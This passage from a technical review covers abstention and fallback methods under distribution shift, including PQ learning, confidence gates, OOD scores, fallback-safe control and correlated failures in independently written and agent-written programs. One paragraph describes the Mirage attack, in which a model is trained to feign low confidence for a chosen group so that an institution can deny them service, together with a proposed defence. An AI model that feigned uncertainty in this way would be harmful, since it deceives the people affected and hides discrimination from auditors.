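under every shift within that distance, apart from a small correction for the limited number of recorded errors. The developer picks the L that makes this worst case equal to the target. To give ρ a concrete meaning, suppose night trips made up 10% of the old data and only their share changes.

| Distance ρ | Share of night trips after the shift | Level L needed for 90% coverage |
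|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.01 | 14% | 93.5% |
| 0.05 | 19% | 96.1% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 99.2% |

The guarantee applies from the first prediction after the shift and does not rely on later hits to balance earlier misses. But the ranges are wider than necessary whenever the shift is smaller than assumed. If the shift is larger than assumed, coverage declines gradually. A range designed for ρ = 0.01 still has about 86% coverage in the worst case at ρ = 0.05.

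Choosing ρ is the difficult part. Cauchois and colleagues suggest searching the validation data for sizeable regions where the model does worst, then setting ρ high enough to reach the target coverage there. They describe this as a heuristic, and it assumes that future shifts will resemble differences already present in the data.

No choice of ρ helps if the new errors are larger than any in the old data, because a quantile of the old errors cannot exceed the largest of them. For the yacht hulls in the engineering benchmark, the median error across methods grew 70-fold. Quantile tracking could eventually have made the ranges wide enough, but only after towing-tank tests had measured the resistance of some hulls at the higher speeds.

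## Declining to answer with a guarantee

Quantile tracking needs outcomes from the new distribution, but a classifier that may abstain can have a guarantee without them if it sees a large batch of the new inputs before it answers. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proved the first such guarantee that holds for arbitrary changes in the inputs.

### Why a system that always answers has no guarantee

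Suppose a system predicts whether a trip takes more than half an hour, and it was trained only on daytime trips. Under rule A, a trip takes more than half an hour if it is longer than 8 km. Rule B gives the same labels by day and the opposite labels at night. Every training trip fits both rules, so no amount of daytime data can show which is correct.

On a night trip, any answer is right under one rule and wrong under the other, so the system's error rates on night trips under the two rules add up to 100%, and at least one is 50% or more. If all the new trips take place at night, a system that always answers cannot be guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. Abstaining on night trips avoids the problem.

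Letting a model abstain does not guarantee accuracy if the developer finalizes the gate before the new inputs arrive. A trained classifier is usually wrong somewhere, perhaps on trips between 7.9 and 8 km. If the gate passes those trips, an adversary can submit only them, and every answer will be wrong. Similar inputs can also cluster without an adversary. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of lung scans, where a new disease can produce many similar cases that look ordinary individually but suspicious as a group.

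Their approach, PQ learning, therefore sets the gate after the system has seen the test inputs but not their labels. P is the training distribution and Q is the test distribution.

### Abstaining where rival classifiers disagree

The algorithm, Rejectron, assumes that one fixed rule labels both the training and test inputs, and that this rule belongs to a known class, such as all thresholds on trip length. With n training examples and n test inputs, it works as follows:

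1. Train a classifier, h, that fits all the training labels.
2. Search the class for the rival classifier, c, with the highest score. The score is the share of test inputs that are not yet flagged and on which c and h disagree, minus n + 1 times the share of training inputs on which they disagree. One disagreement in training costs more than a rival can gain on the test inputs, so the best rival also fits all the training labels.
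3. If the score exceeds a tolerance, ε, flag every input on which c and h disagree, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Each round flags more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds of flagging. The search in step 2 can use an ordinary training procedure. The developer gives each unflagged test input the opposite of h's label, repeats the training examples many times so that they outweigh the relabeled test inputs, and trains again.

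The stopping rule limits errors because the correct labelling rule is itself a possible rival. If h's unflagged errors made up more than a share ε of the test inputs, the correct rule would score above ε and the search would continue.

The gate rarely abstains on new inputs from the training distribution. Every rival agrees with h on all the training inputs, so the gate never flags one of them. A gate that is built from a few simple classifiers and passes thousands of training inputs is unlikely to flag many new inputs from the same distribution.

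### Thresholds on a line

Suppose a trip takes more than half an hour exactly when its distance exceeds some threshold. The training data contain only trips of up to 6 km, which all took less than half an hour, and trips of 9 to 15 km, which all took more. Any threshold between 6 and 9 km fits these data, and h uses 7.5 km. Of 100 test trips, 12 are between 6 and 7.5 km, 8 are between 7.5 and 9 km, and the other 80 are outside the gap between 6 and 9 km.

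With ε = 5%, the first rival has its threshold at 6 km and disagrees with h on 12 trips, so the gate flags everything from 6 to 7.5 km. The next rival has its threshold at 9 km and disagrees on the other 8, so the gate flags those too. No rival now disagrees with h on an answered trip. With ε = 10%, the search stops after one round because the second rival disagrees with h on only 8% of trips, which is below the tolerance.

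| Tolerance ε | Abstentions | Largest possible number of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 0 |
| 10% | 12 | 8 |
| 15% | 0 | 12 |

A stricter gate could abstain wherever any rule that fits the training data disagrees with h. Kalai and Kanade point out in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* that this can mean abstaining on every test input even when there is no shift. Suppose the label is "yes" only for trips whose length falls in some unknown interval, and every training label is "no". The interval could be a few metres wide and contain any length absent from the training data, so the gate abstains on every new length.

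Rejectron abstains on such an interval only if many test trips fall inside it. With 1,000 test trips and ε = 1%, the system could abstain in any gap between neighbouring training lengths that contains more than 10 test trips, and answer "no" elsewhere. The true interval lies inside a single gap, so the system makes at most 10 errors.

### The two bounds

The bounds depend on the complexity of the class, measured by its VC dimension, d. This is the largest number of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible combination. It is 1 for thresholds on a line and 2 for intervals. For any training and test distributions, with probability at least 1 − δ,

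**Errors on test inputs ≤ 2ε\***

**Abstentions on ordinary inputs ≤ ε\***

**where ε\* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.**

The table gives the values for δ = 5%.

| Training examples n | Errors, d = 1 | Abstentions, d = 1 | Errors, d = 10 | Abstentions, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 18.7% | 9.4% | 57.2% | 28.6% |
| 100,000 | 6.3% | 3.2% | 19.9% | 9.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.2% | 1.1% | 6.8% | 3.4% |

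Both bounds shrink roughly as √(d/n), so halving them takes about four times as much data. Without a shift, the error bound for ordinary learning shrinks faster, roughly as d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable for some classes. A developer can lower the tolerance to get fewer errors, but halving the tolerance doubles the bound on abstentions.

The first bound counts errors as a share of all test inputs, including the flagged ones. If the system abstains on 90% of test inputs and is wrong on 2% of the total, then 20% of its answers are wrong.

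The researchers used images of handwritten letters to test whether the method needs to see the test inputs. They trained on 56,000 lower-case letters, and half of each test set was also lower-case. The other half was either capitals or thousands of near-copies of a few images that the letter classifier got wrong. To decide when to abstain, they used a simplified version of the method, a second classifier trained to tell training images from test images. With a suitable cutoff, it made few errors on the test images and rarely abstained on ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to abstain without seeing test inputs, had a reported error rate of 0.8% in the test with capitals but 77% in the test with near-copies.

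### A price for each abstention

PQ learning limits abstentions only on ordinary inputs. In 2021, Kalai and Kanade instead assigned a loss of α to every abstention on a test input and a loss of 1 to every error. α can account for a further medical test or a person's time, so it corresponds to the fallback's loss in the switching rule.

Their gate minimises the worst-case loss over all the rules that fit the training data. The learner can calculate this loss because it depends only on h, the test inputs and the training data. In the threshold example, answering everything leads to 12 errors if the true threshold is 6 km. With α = 0.3, the best choice is to abstain on all 20 trips in the gap, for a total loss of 20 × 0.3 = 6. With α = 0.6, abstaining on all 20 would give a loss of 12, so it is better to abstain on only 4 of the 12 trips below 7.5 km. At most 8 answers can then be wrong, whichever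 threshold is correct, so the worst-case loss is 4 × 0.6 + 8 = 10.4.

The guarantee limits the expected loss per test input:

**Expected loss ≤ α × distance(P, Q) + 2d log₂(3n)/n**

The distance is total variation, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Suppose 30% of test trips are of a kind absent from training and the rest follow the training distribution, so the distance is 0.3. With α = 0.2, d = 1 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.06 + 0.003 = 0.063. A system that knew exactly which trips were new would also incur a loss of 0.06 by abstaining on them.

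Without a shift, only the second term remains, so the bound is 0.3%, compared with 9.4% and 18.7% for Rejectron on the same data. This is consistent with the proof that √(d/n) is unavoidable in PQ learning, because Kalai and Kanade measure only the loss on test inputs and don't separately limit how often the model abstains on the training distribution.

The distance can overstate how difficult a shift is. If training trips are spread evenly from 0 to 10 km and test trips from 0 to 5 km, the distance is 0.5, even though the training data cover the full range of test trips. A sharper version of the bound counts only inputs that are more than k times as common in the test data as in training. In this example, setting k = 2 removes the first term and doubles the second, to 0.6%.

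### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Many systems must answer each input before the next arrives. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, consider T rounds in which an adversary may insert any number of inputs. The remaining inputs, called clean, come independently from one distribution. A fixed rule from a known class labels all inputs correctly, and the learner sees the label after each round. The aim is to make few errors in total and abstain on few clean inputs. Abstentions on inserted inputs do not count against the learner, but it is not told which inputs were inserted.

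Without abstention, even thresholds are too hard to learn. If the threshold lies between 6 and 9 km, the adversary submits a trip of 7.5 km, then keeps submitting the midpoint of the range that could still contain the threshold. If the learner's answers are predictable, some threshold makes all of them wrong.

Abstention solves this if the learner knows the distribution of clean inputs. Yu and Blanchard summarise an earlier algorithm for this case. For thresholds, it tracks the probability that a clean trip falls in the remaining gap. A new trip in the gap divides it in two, and the learner predicts the label that would leave the more probable part, so each error at least halves the gap's probability. Once that probability is below 1/T, the learner abstains on every trip in the gap. Over T = 1,000,000 rounds, it makes at most 20 errors and is expected to abstain on no more than one clean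 trip.

Yu and Blanchard's algorithm, AbstainBoost, works without knowledge of the clean distribution. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it makes at most T^(3a) errors and abstains on at most d²T^(1−a) clean inputs on average, where the developer picks a between 0 and 1/3. With a = 1/4, both bounds grow as T^(3/4), so each halves as a fraction of all rounds when T grows 16-fold.

They also show that some loss is unavoidable for at least one class with d = 1, where every learner faces an adversary that causes an expected T^a/32 errors or T^(1−a)/2 abstentions on clean inputs. With a = 1/2 and a million rounds, that is about 31 errors or 500 abstentions.

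The upper bounds apply to any class with finite d if the adversary fixes its insertions in advance. For an adversary that reacts to the learner, Yu and Blanchard prove similar bounds only for classes with additional structure, such as linear classifiers, and leave the general case open. Slightly weaker bounds hold even if the learner receives labels only for the inputs it answers, which is realistic when nobody records the outcome after an abstention.

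### Imitation that stops or hands over

In driving or robotics, each action affects the situations that follow. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert. The learner has recordings of the expert's situations and actions in a training environment, but only the situations the expert encountered in the test environment, as in dashcam footage from another city. The effects of actions may differ in any way between the environments, for example because one has icy roads. The main results assume that the expert follows the same policy (a rule for choosing actions) in both environments, and that this policy belongs to a known class.

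The SeqRejectron algorithm picks a base policy and a small set of other policies, called validators, all of which fit the training recordings. The system follows the base policy until a validator would act differently, then stops.

A small set of validators is enough. Suppose the learner draws 19 validators and one rival policy at random from the same distribution. By symmetry, each of the 20 is equally likely to depart from the base policy strictly before all the others, so the rival does so on at most 5% of recorded runs. A result from game theory extends this bound to every policy that fits the recordings, including the expert's, if the learner draws the validators from a suitable distribution.

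For deterministic policies, the theorem limits how often the system stops in the training environment and how much more cost it incurs than the expert before stopping in the test environment. The stopping rate and the extra cost as a share of a run's maximum cost both shrink roughly as √(log N / n), where N is the number of policies in the class and n is the number of recordings of each kind. Running Rejectron separately at every step would need a number of recordings that grows with the square of the run's length.

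Costs after the stop do not count, so a car that stops in the middle of a motorway can still satisfy the bound. Goel and colleagues therefore also analyse a handover to the expert, in which the cost covers the whole run. If the system hands over a car that is already skidding, the resulting crash counts against it. They prove bounds for this case too, including for policies that choose actions at random. For these policies, the number of labelled examples must grow at least as 1/ε³ to bring both quantities down to ε, compared with 1/ε² for policies without randomness.

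An experiment tested the handover in LunarLander, a simulated landing task, using three validators and 30 recordings from each environment. The system had trained without wind, and the test added wind and a stronger initial push. With a suitable threshold, the system rarely handed over in the training conditions but did so reliably in the test conditions. The researchers chose the validators with a heuristic, so the theorem does not cover this experiment.

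### When the assumptions fail

All these guarantees assume that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. If roadworks lengthen every 5 km trip to 40 minutes, no rival disagrees with h about those trips, so the gate passes them and every answer is wrong. PQ learning suits tasks where the input alone determines the label. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of whether an image is illegal, but note that the law can also change.

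The correct rule must also belong to the assumed class. In the threshold example, no training trip was longer than 15 km, but the gate passes a 40 km trip because every threshold that fits the data gives the same answer for it. That answer is wrong if drivers cover the distance on a motorway in 25 minutes. If the developer had assumed an interval instead, the gate could have flagged such trips, because the interval could end anywhere beyond 15 km.

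A larger class makes this mistake less likely but weakens the bounds. For a class with d = 100,000, as a large neural network might have, ε\* is still above 300% with a million examples, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee. Noise also limits what a learner can guarantee. If the best rule in the class is wrong on up to 2% of inputs in both distributions, no learner can guarantee that errors on test inputs and abstentions on ordinary inputs will both stay below 5%.

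PQ learning also needs many test inputs. For some classes, keeping the sum of errors and abstentions below ε takes on the order of d/ε² test inputs and as many training examples. A clinic cannot use the method on a single unusual scan. Where immediate answers are necessary, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest applying it afterwards, for example by checking each day's images for groups that the detector should not have classified. In imitation learning, somebody has to record the expert in the new environment first, so the method cannot protect the first drive on an icy road.

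The computation can also be infeasible. Rejectron assumes a training procedure that always finds the best classifier in the class. Kalai and Kanade note that finding it is NP-hard even for simple rules such as "yes if any of these features is present", meaning that no efficient method is known. Developers can train a neural network instead, but if the search misses the correct rule, it may stop too early and the error bound no longer holds. Kalai and Kanade give a version for linear regression that runs in polynomial time.

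AbstainBoost is much further from practical use because it runs a separate learner for every way of labelling every small subset of rounds that might be clean. With 100 rounds and subsets of 10, there are about 17 trillion subsets with 1,024 labellings each, and the proof uses subsets of thousands of rounds.

Even when every assumption holds, the system may answer very few inputs after a shift. In PQ learning, the abstention rate on test inputs is at most the rate on ordinary inputs plus the distance between the training and test distributions. If a hospital replaces its scanner and no new image resembles an old one, that distance is 1, and the system can abstain on every new scan without violating the guarantee. If no input is more than k times as common in the test distribution as in training, the abstention rate on test inputs is at most k times the ordinary rate, but this bound does not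 cover inputs that were absent from training.

The model may therefore abstain mostly on people from groups that are underrepresented in the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning in such cases and recommend collecting more diverse data, even if that costs more.

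## Declining to answer on low confidence

The usual practice is to abstain when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. Unlike PQ learning, this doesn't require a large batch of new inputs or a known class of rules. It also doesn't require a second model or OOD data, and a developer can set the threshold on ordinary validation examples. But there is no guarantee that confidence will still separate right answers from wrong ones after a shift.

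### Error at each answer rate

Each confidence threshold gives an answer rate and an error rate among the answered inputs. Developers judge the gate by the curve of error rate against answer rate across all thresholds. Confidence scores affect this curve only through how they rank the inputs, because raising the threshold removes inputs in order, starting with the lowest-scoring.

Suppose a model classifies ten trips as longer or shorter than half an hour, and only its fifth and ninth most confident predictions are wrong.

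| Answer rate | Error when dropping the least confident | Error with an ideal order |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 22% | 11% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% |

Dropping the trip with the least confident prediction raises the error rate because that prediction was correct. An ideal selector would drop the two wrong predictions first. If the model is right on a fraction *a* of all inputs, an ideal selector that answers a fraction *c* of them has accuracy *a*/*c*, or 100% when *c* is at most *a*.

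Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), measures how far a real gate falls short of this ideal. The gap at a given answer rate is the ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy, and its average over all answer rates summarises the curve. No real gate can close the gap completely if some outcomes are partly random, because the ideal selector is in effect given those outcomes in advance.

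Better calibration barely narrows the gap, since it mostly changes the confidence values and not how they rank the inputs. For a small network on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.008, but the average gap only fell from 0.086 to 0.085. Averaging five networks, which does change the ranking, lowered the gap to 0.065. The thesis also suggests vector scaling, which adjusts the class scores with a learned linear map. The chapter's paper version, *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), advises against it, citing evidence that it makes the ranking worse.

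### The curve under shift

According to Ortiz (2026) in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Kamath and colleagues found in 2020 that confidence-based abstention in question answering fails on questions from a new domain, and they proposed replacing the raw confidence with a calibrator.

Rabanser tested a standard image network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial corruptions of increasing severity. The average gap between its accuracy and the ideal grew from about 0.4 percentage points on clean images to about 10.6 at the highest severity. The gap also grew on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting cancer, when the test images came from a different hospital.

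A growing gap does not by itself show that confidence ranks inputs less well, because a less accurate model leaves more errors to remove. If a gate drops inputs at random, accuracy stays at the model's overall accuracy a, and the average gap is −a ln a, which is 0.05 for a model with 95% accuracy and 0.31 for one with 60%. This value never exceeds 0.37, so the gap of 0.106 is at least 29% of what random dropping would give. On clean images, the figure is about 8% if the network is 95% accurate. Confidence therefore became a poorer guide to which answers were correct, though it remained much better than chance.

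*Beyond Accuracy* ran a larger test on four datasets of satellite and aerial images, using 16 pretrained image encoders, each with a simple classifier on top. The researchers added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five severities, then measured how much accuracy rose when each model abstained on its least confident 10% of images.

This gain shrank towards zero as the corruption grew. It turned slightly negative for one model under cloud and for three under sensor noise, so abstaining removed more correct answers in those cases than abstaining at random would have. The next table gives averages over the models and datasets. The third and fifth columns are approximate because they are calculated from the average accuracy.

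| Images | Accuracy | Most that dropping 10% could add | Average gap | Average gap, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 9.3 points | 0.038 | 0.15 |
| Motion blur, severity 5 | 47% | 5.2 points | 0.148 | 0.35 |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 34% | 3.8 points | 0.187 | 0.37 |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 15% | 1.7 points | 0.201 | 0.28 |

The gain vanished partly because the model misclassified most images under the heaviest cloud. Even an ideal selector could add only 1.7 points of accuracy there by dropping 10% of images, and it would have to abstain on about 82% to get back to 84% accuracy. The confidence ranking also deteriorated, with the average gap rising from about a quarter of the random value to about 70% of it.

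The same arithmetic explains an apparent recovery under sensor noise, where the gap narrowed again beyond the second severity level. Accuracy at those levels was 29% or less, and no ordering of the answers can help much when nearly all of them are wrong.

### Why confident errors get through

Abstention removes errors only if they come with low confidence. In an invented example, a model abstains on 100 of 1,000 ordinary inputs and gets 20 of the other 900 wrong, an error rate of 2.2%. After a shift, it would get 200 more inputs wrong if it answered all 1,000, but 170 of these errors have high confidence, so abstention doesn't remove them. The model now abstains on 150 inputs and gets 190 of the other 850 wrong. The error rate among answers has risen tenfold, to 22.4%, but an operator who monitored only abstentions would see a modest rise, from 10% to 15%.

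In the satellite tests, 9.9% of images received a wrong answer with confidence above 90% and had features that the corruption had shifted by more than the median amount. A confidence threshold of 90% or lower does not remove these errors. They were more common with encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images (14%) than with those pretrained on everyday photographs (6%).

One possible reason is that the satellite encoders' features change too little when the input is corrupted, so the classifier's confidence barely changes either. The similarity between clean and corrupted features was about 0.82 for satellite encoders and 0.61 for the others, where 1 means that the overall arrangement of the features is unchanged. The evidence is only correlational, and one satellite encoder, Panopticon, had stable features (0.79) but the fewest confident errors of all (3%).

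A model's confidence can also stay high when it is missing information. Ortiz asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos and told it to report its confidence. With up to 18 frames per video, raising the confidence threshold for answering cut the error rate from 23.6% to 9.4%, while the answer rate fell from 98.7% to 63.7%. With only 6 frames, the model's median confidence on the same questions was still 0.9.

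With 6 frames instead of the full set, the gate abstained more, with an answer rate of 53.7%, and the same threshold still gave about 9% error. With about 160 answers, the margin of error is over 4 points either way. Ortiz concludes that confidence does not track the available evidence, but an unchanged median can hide changes near the threshold, and only those changes affect a gate.

### Adding an OOD score to confidence

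If confidence misses unfamiliar inputs, the gate can combine it with a score that measures unfamiliarity. Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derived the best way to do this. They assign a cost c_in to abstaining on an ordinary input, c_out to answering an OOD input and 1 − c_in − c_out to a wrong answer on an ordinary input. Let r(x) be the density of OOD inputs at x divided by that of ordinary inputs. The gate should abstain when answering costs more than abstaining:

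**(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − confidence) + c_out × r(x) > c_in**

The first term is the expected penalty for an ordinary error, and the second is the penalty for answering an input that may not belong to the task. The rule reduces to Chow's confidence threshold when c_out = 0, and to a pure OOD detector when ordinary errors carry no penalty.

The rule in effect sets a confidence threshold that rises as inputs become less familiar. The table uses c_in = 0.1 and c_out = 0.2, so the penalty for an ordinary error is 0.7.

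| Density ratio r(x) | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 85.7% |
| 0.1 | 88.6% |
| 0.25 | 92.9% |
| 0.4 | 97.1% |
| Above 0.5 | Always abstains |

A model that declines to answer only when its confidence is below a fixed threshold will answer even a very unfamiliar input if its confidence is high enough, say 99%. Narasimhan and colleagues show that this rule can be arbitrarily bad. An earlier method, SIRC, uses both a confidence score and a score for how unfamiliar the input is, and multiplies transformed versions of the two. It works well in practice, but the best rule adds the scores, so SIRC can do worse than that rule.

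In practice, the developer has to estimate both quantities. The OOD score can come from any existing detector that needs only training data, such as one based on distance. Alternatively, the developer can learn both scores with the help of unlabelled inputs from a deployed system, which include both ordinary and OOD cases. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that the extra loss is at most four times the combined average error of the two estimates. On image benchmarks, they report results competitive with SIRC and other common methods.

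The rule penalises every answer to an OOD input, even a correct one. This makes sense if the input is a photograph of an aeroplane and the classes are cats and dogs. It is less suitable for covariate shift, where a correct answer still exists. Under medium-severity motion blur, the satellite models were still right on 66% of images, and an OOD score that flagged all blurred images would discard those correct answers too.

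### Training the gate with the predictor

A gate can also learn from the model's errors during training. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (Rubi and Katz, 2026) does this for regression. Its network, SelPI, predicts a range with a target interval coverage of 95% and a point estimate inside it, and decides whether to abstain. The obvious alternative is to abstain when the range is wide.

The width of a predicted range is a poor guide to whether the range contains the outcome. The researchers measured how well each signal ranks failures above successes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Over 18 tabular datasets, width had a median score of 0.72 for large errors in the point estimate but only 0.38 for outcomes outside the range. The second score is below chance because wide ranges miss less often. A gate that rejects wide ranges might reject a range of 20 to 60 minutes, which is vague but may be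 correct, and keep one of 38 to 42 minutes, which can easily miss.

SelPI answers only if two gates both accept the input. One gate learns to predict when the outcome will fall outside the predicted range, and the other when the point estimate will be far off. If each gate accepts 85% of inputs, both accept at least 85% + 85% − 100% = 70%. A training penalty discourages the gates from rejecting entirely different inputs, which would reduce the answer rate to this minimum.

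When both methods answered about 70% of the time on the same predictions, the learned gate accepted slightly wider ranges than a width threshold did, but only 5.4% of its ranges missed the outcome, compared with 11.3% for the threshold. The gate had the better score on all 18 datasets when ranges were scored by their width plus a penalty for misses. The gate also did better than gates based on disagreement within an ensemble of five networks.

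To approximate a shift, Rubi and Katz took the input variable that best tracked the model's errors in each dataset and treated the highest fifth of its values as unusual. The learned gate's abstention rate was a median of 19.3 percentage points higher on those inputs, compared with 4.6 for the width threshold. The two ensemble gates had increases of 13.1 and 16.5 points on the 15 datasets where the researchers could compare all the methods.

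This is weak evidence about real shift, partly because the researchers, as they acknowledge, used the errors to choose the unusual inputs. The training data also contained such inputs, so the gate could learn that they were difficult, but it would have no examples from a new sensor or a new kind of case. The learned gates in the cascade experiments failed for a related reason when the second model's errors became hard to predict.

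Joint training also makes it harder to add a gate to an existing system. When Rubi and Katz trained the gate on a frozen predictor, the median result was 5.6% worse, and on one dataset it was 54% worse. A developer also has to train a separate model for each target answer rate. The benefit nearly disappears when all outcomes are about equally noisy. On photographs of faces labelled by age, the gate achieved only 8% of the possible improvement over a width threshold.

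### When abstentions arrive together

Each abstention passes work to someone else, often a human reviewer. Ordinary difficult cases arrive at a fairly steady rate, but a distribution shift can make many inputs unfamiliar at once. Abstentions then increase when reviewers have no spare time to handle them.

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases an hour and its review desk can process 60. If flagged cases arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to review, a standard queueing formula puts the average time to a decision at 1/(60 − f) hours, where f is the number of cases flagged per hour.

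| Flagged share | Flagged cases per hour | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 40 | 3 minutes |
| 5% | 50 | 6 minutes |
| 5.5% | 55 | 12 minutes |
| 5.9% | 59 | 1 hour |
| 15% | 150 | Grows as long as the shift lasts |

If a shift raises the flagged share from 5% to 15%, the backlog grows by 90 cases an hour. After four hours, 360 cases are waiting, and a new one waits six hours. When the share returns to 5%, the desk has time for only 10 extra cases an hour, so it needs another 36 hours to clear the backlog. With 20% more capacity, the backlog would still peak at 312 cases but would take only about 14 hours to clear.

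The operator could instead fix the flagged share at 5% and let the threshold move. The reviewers would then keep up, but the system would answer 100 cases an hour that the old threshold would have flagged. If 40% of those answers are wrong, this adds 40 errors an hour. A fixed threshold tends to protect accuracy but lengthen waits, while a fixed share does the opposite. The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with a late one. The operator can also give the reviewers the cases where an error would do the most harm and use another fallback for the rest.

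Abstention can also hide deliberate discrimination. Rabanser describes an attack, Mirage, in which an institution trains its model to report low confidence for a chosen group of people while keeping its predictions accurate. The institution can then deny those people a service and give the model's uncertainty as the reason. The proposed defence compares confidence with accuracy on a reference dataset to detect whether the model is right more often than its stated confidence implies. It also uses a cryptographic proof to show that the confidence values come from the model in use. The comparison can reveal the attack only if the reference data include enough people from the affected group.

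### Keeping a safe plan within reach

A robot in motion can't wait for a reviewer, and doing nothing may be dangerous. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) reports 20 simulated runs in which an aircraft steered along a runway using a camera and a neural network trained in clear weather. When rain began, the network's position estimates deteriorated at once, and the aircraft left the runway every time. An alarm would help only if the aircraft could still operate safely without those estimates.

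The method builds on model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. It also requires a recovery set, which consists of states in which the robot can stay safe using only its remaining reliable sensors. For a delivery drone that has lost its vision, the set could contain all states in which it has landed away from a road.

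At every step, the controller makes two plans:

1. The main plan pursues the task, using the camera-based estimate of the drone's position.
2. The fallback plan reaches the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, using only the reliable sensors. It must work for every wind within a stated limit and every position error that counts as normal.

Both plans must start with the same action, so after taking it the drone has made progress on its task and can still follow the rest of the fallback plan. If the gate detects a vision failure at the next step, the controller switches to the fallback plan, which it calculated while the position estimate was still good. Otherwise, it makes two new plans. Sinha and colleagues prove that the robot never breaks its safety limits if a fallback plan exists at the start and the gate catches the first failure in time.

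In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road on which it must not land. One controller slowed down and kept the landing area on the near side within reach until it found a plan that could reach the far side. A second controller flew normally and looked for a landing plan only after its vision failed. By then, no safe plan existed, and the drone came down on the road. The first controller flew more slowly even while its vision was working, so this kind of fallback reduces performance on ordinary inputs too.

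The drone simulations assumed a gate that detects every failure immediately. For a real gate, Sinha and colleagues set the threshold with a form of conformal prediction. They record trial runs in which the true position is known and note the gate's anomaly score when each failure begins. The threshold must be low enough to catch nearly all of these failures as they begin, because the fallback plan may no longer be safe if the alarm comes later.

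To guarantee safety in 95% of runs, the method needs at least 20 recorded failures, and for 99% it needs at least 100. With fewer, the gate has to raise an alarm every time. The guarantee also requires that new failures resemble the recorded ones, and it weakens as the two distributions diverge. The guarantee holds even if the anomaly score is only weakly related to the position error, but the gate then raises many false alarms, and the drone keeps landing when nothing is wrong.

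## Whether the main model and the fallback fail together

The drone's landing plan works after a camera failure because it doesn't rely on the camera. Most fallbacks share more with the main model, such as training data, inputs or assumptions. If both models fail on the same cases, even a perfect gate helps little.

### Equal accuracy, unequal gain

Suppose the main model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 inputs, and the developer can choose between two fallbacks, A and B, which are each wrong on 150.

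| | A right | A wrong | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model right | 840 | 60 | 770 | 130 |
| Main model wrong | 10 | 90 | 80 | 20 |

A perfect gate, which flags exactly the main model's errors, reduces errors from 100 to 90 with A and to 20 with B. A more realistic gate might flag 80% of the main model's errors and 10% of its correct answers. With this gate, A corrects 8 errors and introduces 6, a net reduction of 2. B corrects 64 and introduces 13, a net reduction of 51.

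Fallbacks A and B are equally accurate, so always using either one instead of the main model adds 50 errors. To distinguish them, the developer has to count the inputs on which only the main model or only the fallback is right. If the two models' errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 10% × 15% = 1.5% of inputs, or 15 of the 1,000.

### Independently written programs

Software engineers tested for shared failures long before machine learning was common. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority output. The expected gain in reliability assumes that the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption with 27 programs that students at two universities wrote from one specification. Each program had to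 decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After passing 200 acceptance tests, all 27 ran on the same million random inputs.

Six programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced about 127 such cases.

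The results include a real example of the contrast between A and B. Version 8 failed on 323 inputs. The table shows how three other versions would have performed as its fallback with a perfect gate.

| Fallback | Its own failures | Failures shared with version 8 | Version 8 failures corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 21 | 92 | 0 | 323 |
| Version 25 | 97 | 94 | 229 |
| Version 20 | 936 | 323 | 0 |

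Versions 21 and 25 are almost equally reliable, but only version 21 would correct every failure of the main model. Version 20 is right on 99.9% of inputs but would correct none of those failures.

Many shared failures came from similar misunderstandings. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different result at limited precision. Knight and Leveson attributed this fault to a poor understanding of numerical analysis, not to the specification. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson called some of the critics' statements inaccurate.

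In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests. At least two failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Programs written in different languages also failed together. Among the 146 such pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs made the same mistake of using the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them.

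A majority vote of three programs still lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131. One program with 10,469 failures accounts for 218 of the 387, and the other two programs in a vote could almost always outvote it. But a vote cannot correct a failure that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups of three failed 419 times.

### Accuracy before and after a shift

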